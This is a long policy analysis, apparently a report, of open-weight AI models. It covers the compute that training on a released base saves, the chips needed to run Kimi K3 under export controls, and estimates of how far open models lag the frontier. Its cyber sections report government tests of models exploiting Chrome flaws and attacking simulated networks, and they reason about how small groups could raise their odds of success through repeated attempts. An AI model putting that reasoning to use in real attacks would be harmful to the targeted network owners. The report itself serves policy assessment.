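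Reinforcement learning takes far more computation than this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in enough detail to put an upper limit on it. DeepSeek started from its own V3-Base, but it had already published those weights, so anyone with enough chips could have done the same. At each step of training R1-Zero, the first version of R1, the model received 32 questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and wrote 16 answers to each. The run lasted 10,400 steps. The limit on the length of an answer was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, so the model wrote at most

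(8,200 × 512 × 32,768) + (2,200 × 512 × 65,536) ≈ 211 billion tokens

Reinforcement learning added at most 1.9% to the compute used to pretrain V3. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight and training on it takes about six, so the whole reinforcement learning run would have taken 1.7 trillion operations per active weight if every answer had reached the length limit. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 89 trillion. Most answers were far below the limit, so the actual share was much smaller.

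Reasoning training adds proportionally more when measured in chip-hours, because chips work less efficiently when a model writes long answers one token at a time. DeepSeek put the training of R1-Zero and R1 together at 147,000 H800 hours, compared with 2.66 million for V3's pretraining, so pretraining accounted for 95% of the combined total.

This small addition changed the model a great deal. During the run, R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

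### Chinese models built on Llama

Chinese developers were building on American weights by the spring of 2023, when a group of researchers in China released Chinese-LLaMA. Meta had trained the first Llama on very little Chinese text, so the group added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to the model's vocabulary and continued pretraining on Chinese text. They needed only a small fraction of the trillion or more tokens Meta had used. The military model that Reuters reported on in 2024 also started from Llama.

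The model best known for supposedly depending on Llama used its architecture but not its trained weights. In November 2023 the Beijing startup 01.AI released Yi-34B, which went to the top of a popular ranking of open models. A developer then noticed that Yi had the same architecture as Llama, with two components renamed. Some people concluded that China's best open model was an American one in disguise. 01.AI restored the original names and said it had trained the model from scratch.

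An architecture specifies which operations a model performs, in what order and on how many numbers at once. It can't do anything useful without trained weights. Yi-34B has 60 layers that are each 7,168 numbers wide, and Meta never published a Llama model with those dimensions, so 01.AI cannot simply have copied the weights. 01.AI says it pretrained the model on 3.1 trillion tokens, which would take about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If so, using Llama's architecture saved it no pretraining compute. It did not have to design and test an architecture of its own, and its model could run on software that others had written for Llama. But Meta had already described the architecture in a paper, so keeping the weights secret would not have prevented either benefit.

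In January 2025, DeepSeek published six distilled models along with R1, four built on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models and two on those of Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek used R1 and V3 to generate about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them worked solutions to reasoning problems, and threw out solutions with wrong answers. It then fine-tuned the Qwen and Llama models on the examples, without reinforcement learning.

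| Starting model | Developer | AIME 2024 score after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 70.0% |

Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek's distillation into the 32-billion-parameter model used about 4 billion tokens, as Epoch AI estimates, Alibaba's pretraining supplied about 99.98% of that model's training tokens. This excludes the tokens used to train the teacher model. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the same Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, but that version scored only 47% on AIME. The distilled version scored 25 points higher because it learned from the teacher, a much larger model.

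By the time Meta's release added two more options, a Chinese developer had no particular need for American weights. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat a Llama model more than twice its size.

### Composer and its Chinese base

By 2026 the best-documented case was of an American company building on a Chinese model, rather than the reverse. Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming its base model. Users soon found that the base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this and that its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot did not object, and said in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces that Cursor was using the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks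 AI, a hosting company.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a mix of data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in copies of the environment where customers would use the model. On CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 58.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%.

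Cursor trained the model for the kind of work that CursorBench measures, so public tests are a better guide to how far the improvement extends. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on the same test when Cursor ran it, but Moonshot reported 73.0%. Compared with Moonshot's figure, Composer 2 hardly improved.

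Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi K2.5, and the rest from Cursor's own training. Two months later, the company released Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights. *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The Japanese version of its product page, *Composer 2.5を発表*, states that 85% of the compute went into additional training, so the base model's share fell from about 25% to 15%. Cursor therefore added about three times the compute in Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2 and about 5.7 times for Composer 2.5.

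VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* took Robinson's figure as a sign that the base matters less than people think. But the figure measures how much compute Cursor saved, and the final model may depend on its base far more than that. DeepSeek's method shows why. It rewards each of the 16 answers to a question according to how much better it is than the group's average. If all 16 are wrong, they are all average, and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem. The chance that at least one of its 16 answers is right is

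1 − (1 − p)^16

With the 15.6% that V3-Base scored on AIME, this comes to 93%, though the true figure is lower because p varies from problem to problem. A weaker base model with a 0.1% chance would produce a correct answer for only 1.6% of problems, wasting almost all the computation. The method wouldn't work at all with random weights. Cursor's three units of training were useful only because someone had already used the first unit to train the base model.

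### What the recipient inherits

Cursor also tested how much a better base helps. It continued pretraining a smaller Qwen model for three different lengths of time, briefly fine-tuned each version, and then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also did better after reinforcement learning. A recipient can therefore improve a base before starting reinforcement learning, but a poor base limits the results of later training.

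Researchers disagree about how firm that ceiling is. Some argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. If so, the model's average score should rise, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts should not. Cursor found that both rose during the training of Composer 2. Rush suggests in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. Cursor's result is from a single company and covers programming tasks, most of them private, but it is evidence against a fixed ceiling.

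The size of the base is much harder to change. Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 both have 1.04 trillion parameters and use 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor thinks they are probably smaller than closed models of similar ability. The recipient also inherits the original developer's choice of training data, and continued pretraining only partly makes up for gaps. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in DeepSeek's table probably beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama because Alibaba had pretrained Qwen especially on mathematics.

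A country building on someone else's base model gets a better base only when another developer decides to publish one. Sharma considers this the real dependence. The country can keep the weights it has downloaded forever, but it falls behind without the next release. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. Recipients can hedge by using several suppliers, and Southeast Asia's main regional models already combine American and Chinese bases, but switching takes work. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the American delivery company DoorDash told two committees of the US House of Representatives it might need six months to replace one Chinese model that is part of a larger system.

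### The growing share of reinforcement learning

The table shows what share of the compute a developer would have saved by starting from the same base model and adding the same training. That share fell from 95% for DeepSeek's R1 to 15% for Cursor's Composer 2.5, 16 months later, partly because developers now use more compute for reinforcement learning. In July 2025 xAI said that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that post-training for its V3.2 model had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining.

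| Model | Released | Added training, compared with the base | Pretraining subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | March 2023 | 0.03% | 99.97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% | 95% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Roughly equal | About 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% | Less than 91% |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | About 3 times | About 25% |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | About 5.7 times | About 15% |

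These companies count in different ways, and Cursor is an unusual case because it wanted a model for one kind of work and had a lot of suitable data. DeepSeek's figures may be more typical of a company that makes general models with limited hardware, and by those figures the subsidy was still around 90% at the end of 2025.

The recipient can save just as much compute even when the base model's share of the total falls. Cursor avoided the same amount of pretraining with both versions of Composer, and the share fell only because Cursor used more compute of its own. If a developer publishes a model after reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1, the recipient doesn't have to repeat that training either.

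Still, matching a developer that doesn't share its post-training now takes more chips than before. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, on about 30 trillion tokens. That comes to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4 million H100-hours at the speed of Meta's Llama run. If Robinson's figure refers to operations, Cursor's own training for Composer 2 would have taken another 12 million H100-hours. Cursor used Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that export controls keep from Chinese buyers.

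Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across several sites than pretraining, because most of the work is running copies of the model. Cursor's run used chips in three regions. After each training step, the company sent the other sites only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model of about a terabyte. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in several smaller data centres, though the November 2026 rule treats data centres that pool their work as a single data centre.

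### Who gains most

Developers with few chips save the most time by starting from a released base. The table shows how long the two parts of Composer 2 would take with different numbers of H100s, assuming the work divides perfectly among them.

| H100s | Pretraining the Kimi base | Cursor's added training |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.3 years | 6.8 years |
| 2,048 | 81 days | 8 months |
| 20,000 | 8 days | 25 days |
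| 1 million | 4 hours | 12 hours |

A laboratory with 200 chips could not have pretrained such a model in a useful time. If it downloads the model, it can do a light fine-tune in a few days, but it still can't do a training run like Cursor's. For a company with 20,000 chips, downloading the model saves about a week of computing. These figures cover only the final run. Experiments and failed runs cost laboratories several times as much as final runs, so a download may save several times more.

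Many companies need even less than a light fine-tune. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. IANS reports that neither company has paid the developers anything. The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) point out that companies can rename such models and build them into other products, which makes it hard to tell where they are used.

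Once it had access to more chips, Cursor began training a model from scratch instead of building on Kimi K2.5. Robinson had already said in March that the company would do full pretraining in the future, Dataconomy reports. In May, Cursor was training a much larger model with SpaceX, which had merged with xAI and went on to buy Cursor in August. The two companies were using ten times as much total compute, on a cluster that Cursor describes as equal to a million H100s. If they had started from Kimi K2.5 again, the subsidy would have been about 1.5%, and they would have been limited to a smaller model. Politics also played a part. Cursor told the House committees it would look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

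This supports Just Security's objection that another open model adds little for a state like China. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot can all produce a good base model, and an American one of the same quality would save them a few weeks or months at most. The objection is weaker for Chinese universities, startups and military institutes, most of which can't pretrain a large model and would have no base model without a free one. But they can already download Chinese ones, so an American release helps them only if it is better.

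If the American base model is much better than their own, the largest Chinese laboratories gain too. The table assumes that a laboratory knows how to train an equally good base and lacks only the time. When the American company is also ahead in methods and data, a rival may need months of research before it can even start the training run, and downloading the model saves it that work. It would still have to do its own post-training on the chips it has. If it later wanted a larger model than the one it had downloaded, it would face the same problem as Cursor in the spring of 2026, but without Cursor's access to a million H100s.

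## The chips needed to run a released model

To build anything on a released model, recipients need enough chips to run it. The number depends on the model's size, how many people use it at once and how much text each person gives it.

### One copy of Kimi K3

A model can answer at a reasonable speed only if the chips hold all of its weights in their own memory. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, according to Moonshot's model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, but all of them must be in memory because the next token may need different ones. Moonshot released the weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits per weight. It rounded the weights to this precision during post-training so that the model learned to work with them, which makes the 4-bit version the original rather than a degraded copy.

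Holding a copy of the model takes at least 20 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting any working memory. Hyperstack, a cloud company, downloaded the file and measured 1,561 gigabytes. The 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. MXFP4 also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which adds about 88 gigabytes, and the rest is presumably parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

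Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 doesn't specify hardware, but Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips because inference is more efficient when many chips share fast links. Much smaller set-ups also work. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, lists eight of Nvidia's B300s, eight of AMD's MI355Xs, or at least 16 B200s. Eight B200s aren't enough because they have at most 1,536 gigabytes of memory between them, 25 gigabytes less than the model needs.

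Chinese companies are more likely to have H200s. Soon after the release, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face ran Kimi K3 on 16 of them, in two servers, and published the measurements. The weights took up 103 of the 141 gigabytes on each chip. The software set aside another 8 gigabytes for the cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier text so that the chips don't have to recalculate them for every new token. The cache could hold about 309,000 tokens in total, enough for 54 conversations of 5,700 tokens each but only three of 100,000. Agents, which use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, can easily reach 100,000 tokens.

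Speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. For each token, the chips read the active weights, about 52 gigabytes for Kimi K3. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so 16 of them could in theory produce nearly 1,500 tokens a second for a single user. In practice they produced 16.8, which the user blamed on the H200's inability to calculate with 4-bit numbers without unpacking them first. On 16 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, vLLM reached 118 tokens a second, and 370 when a small model predicted several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check at once.

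Operators usually save bandwidth by answering many requests together, since the chips can read a weight once and use it for all of them. This helps less with a mixture of experts, because different requests need different experts. Kimi K3 picks 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for each token. If the picks were random, the share of experts that 54 requests need between them would be

1 − (1 − 16/896)^54 = 62%

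compared with 1.8% for one request. On the 16 H200s, 54 simultaneous requests produced 147 tokens a second in total, only nine times as many as a single request. Once nearly all the experts are in use anyway, further requests add little reading, which is one reason why large deployments are more efficient.

The chips also have to exchange results in every layer. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 on 192 combinations of server layout, network and software settings. On average, communication took up 89% of the time. The fastest combination finished in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in 3.55. The simulations suggest that slow links between chips, like those of the H800, limit inference as well as training.

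### Copies under the remote-access limit

The November 2026 rule limits remote access to 12 million TPP, where TPP is peak speed times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so at most 757 of them fit within the limit.

The table shows how many copies of Kimi K3 would fit within the limit. The H100 row assumes three servers of eight chips per copy, and the other rows use the set-ups described above.

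| Chip | Memory | TPP | Chips within the limit | Chips per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 15,832 | 757 | 24 | 31 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 15,832 | 757 | 16 | 47 |
| B200 | Up to 192 GB | 36,000 | 333 | 16 | 20 |
| B300 | 288 GB | About 54,000 | 222 | 8 | 27 |

With the theoretical minimum of 18 H100s per copy, there would be room for 42.

The H200 allows 50% more copies than the H100 because the two chips have the same TPP but the H200 has more memory. TPP measures only arithmetic, and inference often leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. At 147 tokens a second, the 16 H200s were using about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. A well-tuned service would use much more, but a limit on TPP is still an imprecise way to control inference.

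Based on the H200 measurements, 47 copies could handle about 2,500 short requests at once, or 141 agents with 100,000 tokens each. That is plenty for a research group but far too little for a popular chatbot. BIS has tolerated larger amounts elsewhere. Export Compliance Daily reported that an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year, because BIS saw no significant security risk in such volumes. That is about 1,700 H200s, enough to run 106 copies.

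A company could also rent chips in several data centres. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, and a training run would be hard to split between unlinked sites because its chips need to communicate constantly. Copies of a finished model can run independently, so a company might be able to stay under the limit at each site by giving each one a separate job.

### The argument that controls limit scale

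The main reply to the claim that open release defeats chip controls is that, because of these costs, the controls still limit scale.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, wrote *The Rise of DeepSeek* (Heim, 2025) a week after DeepSeek released R1, in response to people who saw the model as proof that the controls had failed. In the version published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, he argues that controls can hardly stop an individual training run but can hold back a whole ecosystem. AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute for deployment, he writes, and reasoning models need even more because they write long chains of thought before answering. A shortage of chips would therefore raise China's costs and limit how widely it can use AI.

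That figure doesn't hold for every company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on inference in 2024, compared with $5 billion on R&D compute. But a shortage of chips limits R&D too. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that American companies can run far more experiments than their Chinese competitors, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips his company's main constraint.

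ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* agrees that inference matters but argues that the controls were badly designed to limit it because they focused on training hardware. The H20, for example, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory and higher bandwidth, so it is poor for training but good for generating text. Moonshot has access to some H20s and used them to run some of the tests it reported for Kimi K3.

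How much the controls limit scale depends on how many chips each country has, and public estimates are rough. In a spring 2025 survey of large AI clusters, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the surveyed computing power and China had 15%. The survey covered only a minority of the world's clusters and is now old. If the ratio is still about right, the United States could run about five times as many copies of the same model as China could.

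The number of copies that individual companies could run can differ much more. If the cluster that Cursor and SpaceX were using in May really is equal to a million H100s, it could hold more than 41,000 copies of Kimi K3. Several Chinese internet companies had each received 10,000 H200s by November, enough to hold 625 copies, though these companies also have other chips.

### When a few copies are enough

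The reply is weakest for tasks that need only a few copies, such as looking for a way into an enemy's computer network. Running one copy of Kimi K3 on 16 H200s uses 2% of the remote-access limit. The chips would cost about $480,000 at $30,000 each, and Hyperstack rented out a working set-up for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Any government and many criminal groups can afford this.

The main limit on such a team is the quality of the model. In a simulated network attack that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. The best earlier open-weight model had scored 24%, and the closed frontier models scored well above both. The testers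 had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get those results.

A team with enough chips can make up for some of this by trying again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9^n

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten attempts, about the same as one attempt by the best closed models, and 90% after 22. The real chance per attempt is very uncertain, since one success in ten trials is compatible with anything from less than 1% to about 45%. Repeated attempts also help less against a live network, because defenders may notice the failures and the same weakness in the model may cause all of them. A team that searches for flaws in a copy of the software on its own machines has no defenders to worry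 about.

Chip controls therefore do little to stop small groups from using an open-weight model for this kind of work. Withholding the weights of a better model would do more, if they can't get an equally good one elsewhere.

### When an economy wants millions of agents

If China wanted to run a million Kimi K3 agents at the same time, it would need about 296,000 H200s with 54 agents sharing each copy of the model. If each agent had 100,000 tokens of context, only three could share a copy, and China would need 5.3 million H200s.

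Better software and newer chips can avoid much of that increase. vLLM's *Kimi K3* describes how to use 16 MI355Xs to serve 48 requests at once, each with up to a million tokens. These chips have twice the H200's memory, and the setup moves some of the cache to the servers' ordinary memory, which is much cheaper. At that rate, a million agents would need about 333,000 chips. But the MI355X is too powerful for BIS's case-by-case review, so a Chinese buyer would face a presumption of denial.

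Chip controls limit what China can do with a released model, but how much they do so depends on export licensing. If 600,000 H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong in November, they could run about two million short requests at once. Letting them into the mainland would do more for large-scale use of Kimi K3 than releasing another open model of the same size.

### Smaller and compressed models

The same number of chips can run more copies of a smaller model, and many jobs don't need the best model available. The table shows how many copies of some smaller open-weight models would fit on 757 H200s, the most allowed under the remote-access limit.

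| Model | Size of the weights | H200s per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 16 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 630 GB | 8 | 94 |
| K2-Horizon 375B, at 4 bits | About 190 GB | 2 | 378 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, at 16 bits | About 64 GB | 1 | 757 |

The third model uses only 23 billion parameters per token, less than a quarter as many as Kimi K3, so each token also takes less reading and arithmetic. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the model is the best or second-best open-weight model on most tests of programming and agent work. It beats a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of using software tools, but is well behind the closed models on difficult science questions. The comparison apparently leaves out Kimi K3, since it ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models on Terminal-Bench, where Moonshot reports 88.3% for Kimi K3 and 82.7% for GLM-5.2. Still,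 an economy could use a model like this for most of its routine work and save the large one for the hardest tasks.

Compression reduces the hardware needed further. A hosting company's guide, *Kimi K2.5*, describes a version of that model with roughly 2 bits per weight that needs about 375 gigabytes of memory. Some or all of that can be a server's ordinary memory, so a patient user can run a trillion-parameter model with few AI chips or none. At the same ratio, Kimi K3 would need about a terabyte and would fit on eight H200s instead of 16. But rounding the weights more coarsely than in training makes the model less accurate, and ordinary memory is far too slow to serve many people. Compression is therefore most useful to those who need only a few copies, whom chip controls already restrict least.

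### Running it on Chinese chips

A Chinese company can also run Kimi K3 without any American chips. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* gives instructions for Huawei's Ascend processors, using a converted version of the weights that takes up 1.49 terabytes. The set-up has four servers with 16 processors each, which amounts to 32 of Huawei's 910C chips because each chip package contains two processors. It can handle up to 64 requests at once, each with up to 133,000 tokens. The instructions do not include speed measurements, so it is unclear how the set-up compares with 16 H200s. The smaller Kimi K2.6 fits on one such server in compressed form, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*.

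Even perfectly enforced export controls therefore could not keep China from using a released model of this size, but they could limit how much it uses one. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If all of them had been used for Kimi K3, they could have run 6,250 copies and handled 400,000 requests at once, with no chips left for training. Huawei has probably increased production since then, but its chips need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. The four-server set-up uses 4.1 terabytes of it.

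## How far open models trail the frontier

Premise 4 of the argument was that the recipient of a released model could not soon have obtained an equivalent another way. How soon it could have done so depends mostly on the lag, which is the time other models take to reach a level a frontier model has already reached. Estimates of the lag for the best open-weight models of 2026 range from three to eight months.

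### Open behind closed, and China behind the United States

People use "the gap" to mean two different lags. One is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones, which is how long anyone in the world must wait to download a model as capable as those OpenAI's or Anthropic's customers can use today. The other is the time Chinese models take to match American ones, which chip controls are supposed to lengthen.

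In 2024 the gap between open and closed models had little to do with the gap between Chinese and American models, because the best open-weight models were American. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and that the first to do so was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

Chinese companies then took the lead in open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. An open Qwen model from July scored 145.8. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

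Chinese companies also release most of their best models openly. Alibaba keeps its Qwen Max models closed, but the preview of Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on the ECI, slightly below Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released openly on the same day. The best open model is now usually also the best Chinese model, so the same measurement shows how far both open models and Chinese models trail the frontier. The two lags would differ again if an American company openly released a frontier model, or if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from openly releasing theirs. A Chinese laboratory may also have a better model that it hasn't released.

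The Chinese lag matters for more than chip controls because, Amodei argues, American companies can slow down for safety's sake only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

### The measurements

Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

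The word "significantly" makes this test generous to open models. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required a higher actual score instead, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, which was above the 150.0 that GPT-5 reached in August 2025 but below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro reached on 18 November 2025. On scores alone, K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it came out, and the lag grew by a day for every day without a better open model.

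Open models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This is another reason to think that four months is a somewhat low estimate of the lag.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has estimated how far open models lag in cyberattack skill rather than general ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also ran each model ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI had measured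 lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has shrunk on its tests. It made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

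1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

In May, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It did this by finding the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, with equal weight for five domains: cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

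The table also includes two later results from Epoch AI. *Open-weight models* lists one on assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports one on cyber skills.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
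| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Best tested | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

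I can't see a trend in these figures that would survive the differences in method.

The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the lag will grow to as much as nine months, because China has less access to rented chips and American companies now defend themselves better against distillation.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, before the model's weights were released. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests: ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the 32-step network attack.

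| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 |

The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's earlier test and 24% in the joint assessment, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable.

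The institutes call the results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some tests, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for the other models. The American models ran without their usual safeguards. The simulated network had no defenders, deliberately included a route to the end, and carried no penalty for setting off alarms. From the one complete run, the institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access.

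They didn't convert any of this into months. But Mythos Preview dates from April, and the best open model was still far below it more than three months later. The four-month lag was behind models from before that jump, and UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict when open models will make the same jump.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier vary widely. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was level with American models about two months older. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, it was five months behind. In the simulated network attack, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. CAISI estimated an overall lag of eight months.

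Easy tests hide part of the gap between models. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14 times, as high. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time, but if V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, a gain of only nine points. On a mathematics test based on a school competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give a related warning in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own era.

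Developers also tune their models to public tests. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench it scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The wording of a prompt can also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower.

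The lag is usually longest in work that takes many steps. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. In CAISI's earlier tests of DeepSeek's models, the gaps were also largest in software engineering and cyber tasks.

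All of these studies are limited to models that researchers can access. Epoch AI notes that leading American companies don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the ECI suggests. Chinese companies may also have better models they haven't released, in which case China is less far behind than open models are.

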